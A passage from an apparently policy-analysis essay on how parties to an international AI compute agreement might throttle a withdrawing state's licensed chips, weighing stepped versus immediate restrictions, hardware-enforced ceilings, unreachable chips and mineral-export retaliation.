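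Pausing for talks at the early steps gives the state little extra compute. If the remaining parties stayed at 75% for five extra days before moving to 50%, the state would gain 1.25 fleet-days. They could therefore promise to delay the next step automatically, perhaps once per step, while the state was waiting for an answer to a question. Without such a rule, a slow reply from one member could do real harm. Ansari lists how to handle unresponsive signatories as an open problem for any system in which several governments must approve a computation.

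### A ceiling on replies

A ceiling would limit how far the remaining parties go, however the withdrawing state retaliates. The half-speed promise to a frightened state is one example. The remaining parties might also promise never to speed up the schedule in response to a tariff or a mineral ban. Even if each side slightly overestimated the other's last action, as the volunteers in the finger-pressing experiment did, the compute restrictions couldn't keep growing as the dispute escalated.

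The state would have to trust that promise unless the hardware enforced it. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that restrict what later rules may contain, but consider them hard to build. They find a ratchet more feasible, under which a chip accepts only changes that loosen its restrictions. For a ceiling of this kind, a chip without a licence would have to fall back to half speed instead of stopping. A frightened state would find that very reassuring, but so would a racing state, because the remaining parties would have given up their last step.

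### If half the chips are out of reach

In another version of the example, the remaining parties control only 50,000 of the 100,000 chips. The others might be older models without licensing functions or be in undiscovered locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's search, which targeted large and visible facilities, located only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. In practice, the remaining parties might not know whether they control half the fleet or nearly all of it.

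The uncontrolled chips keep running after day 180, so the restrictions can delay the training of a large model but can't prevent it. The table shows when a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run would finish if the state used every available chip for it.

| Response | FLOP by day 180 | Run started on day 0 ends | Run started at exit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | Day 167 | Day 257 |
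| Stepped response | 4.05 × 10²⁶ | Day 243 | Day 401 |
| Immediate refusal | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | Day 288 | Day 423 |

For a run that begins on day 0, immediate refusal adds a delay of about four months, and the stepped response adds two and a half. Both delays are substantial, given that Finke puts the current American lead over China at around seven months. For a run that begins at exit, the delays from the two restrictions differ by only three weeks.

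Immediate refusal still does best against a racing state, but its lead over the stepped response halves, from 3 points to 1.5. If nothing else changes, the remaining parties would have to be 77% sure that the state was racing before choosing it, up from 63%. Immediate refusal might also do less damage to the other kinds of state, because they could move public services to chips that nobody can restrict. If that damage also halved, the threshold would return to 63%.

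A racing state that expected restrictions could train on the 50,000 chips out of the remaining parties' reach and run its hospitals and banks on the 50,000 they control. The training run would then take 333 days under all three responses. Throttling would slow only those services, and the government could blame the remaining parties for the slowdown. In that situation, the remaining parties would lose nothing by granting generous exemptions for essential services.

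Finke works with the extreme case, in which no member can stop another's chips at all. All three responses then leave the state with 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments stay in the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations.

### If the state cuts mineral exports

Suppose instead that the remaining parties control all 100,000 chips, and the withdrawing state bans exports of gallium and germanium as soon as they restrict any of the chips. The ban begins on day 30 under the stepped response and on day 0 under immediate refusal. If the remaining parties' chipmakers hold 60 days' stock of both materials, they run short from day 90 under the stepped response and from day 60 under immediate refusal.

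The mild first throttle now looks like a poor choice, because the 75% cap takes only 7.5 fleet-days (2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP) from the state in its first month but brings on the same ban as a much harsher measure would. The remaining parties could drop that step, leave the installed chips at full speed until day 60 and then go straight to 50%. The state would get 97.5 fleet-days instead of 90, and the chipmakers would have until day 120.

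The ban could also remove the case for steps. In the table of scores, the stepped response beats imposing no restriction by 2 points against a bargaining state and by 3 against a racing one. If the ban lowers the remaining parties' score by more than 3 points, imposing no restriction does better than the stepped response against all three kinds of state. Immediate refusal would still be the best response to a state that was almost certainly racing, unless the ban lowered the score by more than 6 points.

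The two sides might agree on day 60 to lift both the latest restriction and the mineral ban, as the United States and China did with theirs in 2025. If the state then ran its chips at full speed, it would have 172.5 fleet-days by day 180, or 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. A racing state could use a mineral ban to regain nearly all the compute it had lost. The remaining parties would do better to lift the throttle only when the state meets the published conditions on inspection and training, and to offer something else for the minerals, such as tariff relief.

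Governments sometimes decide against such a ban. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that in November China threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule and called for talks in the same statement. It then left its mineral ban suspended. One economist's explanation, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, is that Chinese officials could see that divisions within the American administration were behind the new curbs, so they had reason to stay on good terms with the president. China also had a trade truce to lose. A state that has just left an AI agreement may have less to lose, unless the remaining parties keep some of its trade out of the dispute.

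In both variations, immediate refusal is still the strongest response to a racing state, at least while a mineral ban is tolerable, and the most dangerous response to a frightened one. The stepped response is still the best answer to a bargaining state when half the chips are out of reach, though it puts less pressure on the state. If the state can answer a mild throttle with a costly mineral ban, the remaining parties may do better to spend the notice period negotiating and leave the installed chips alone.
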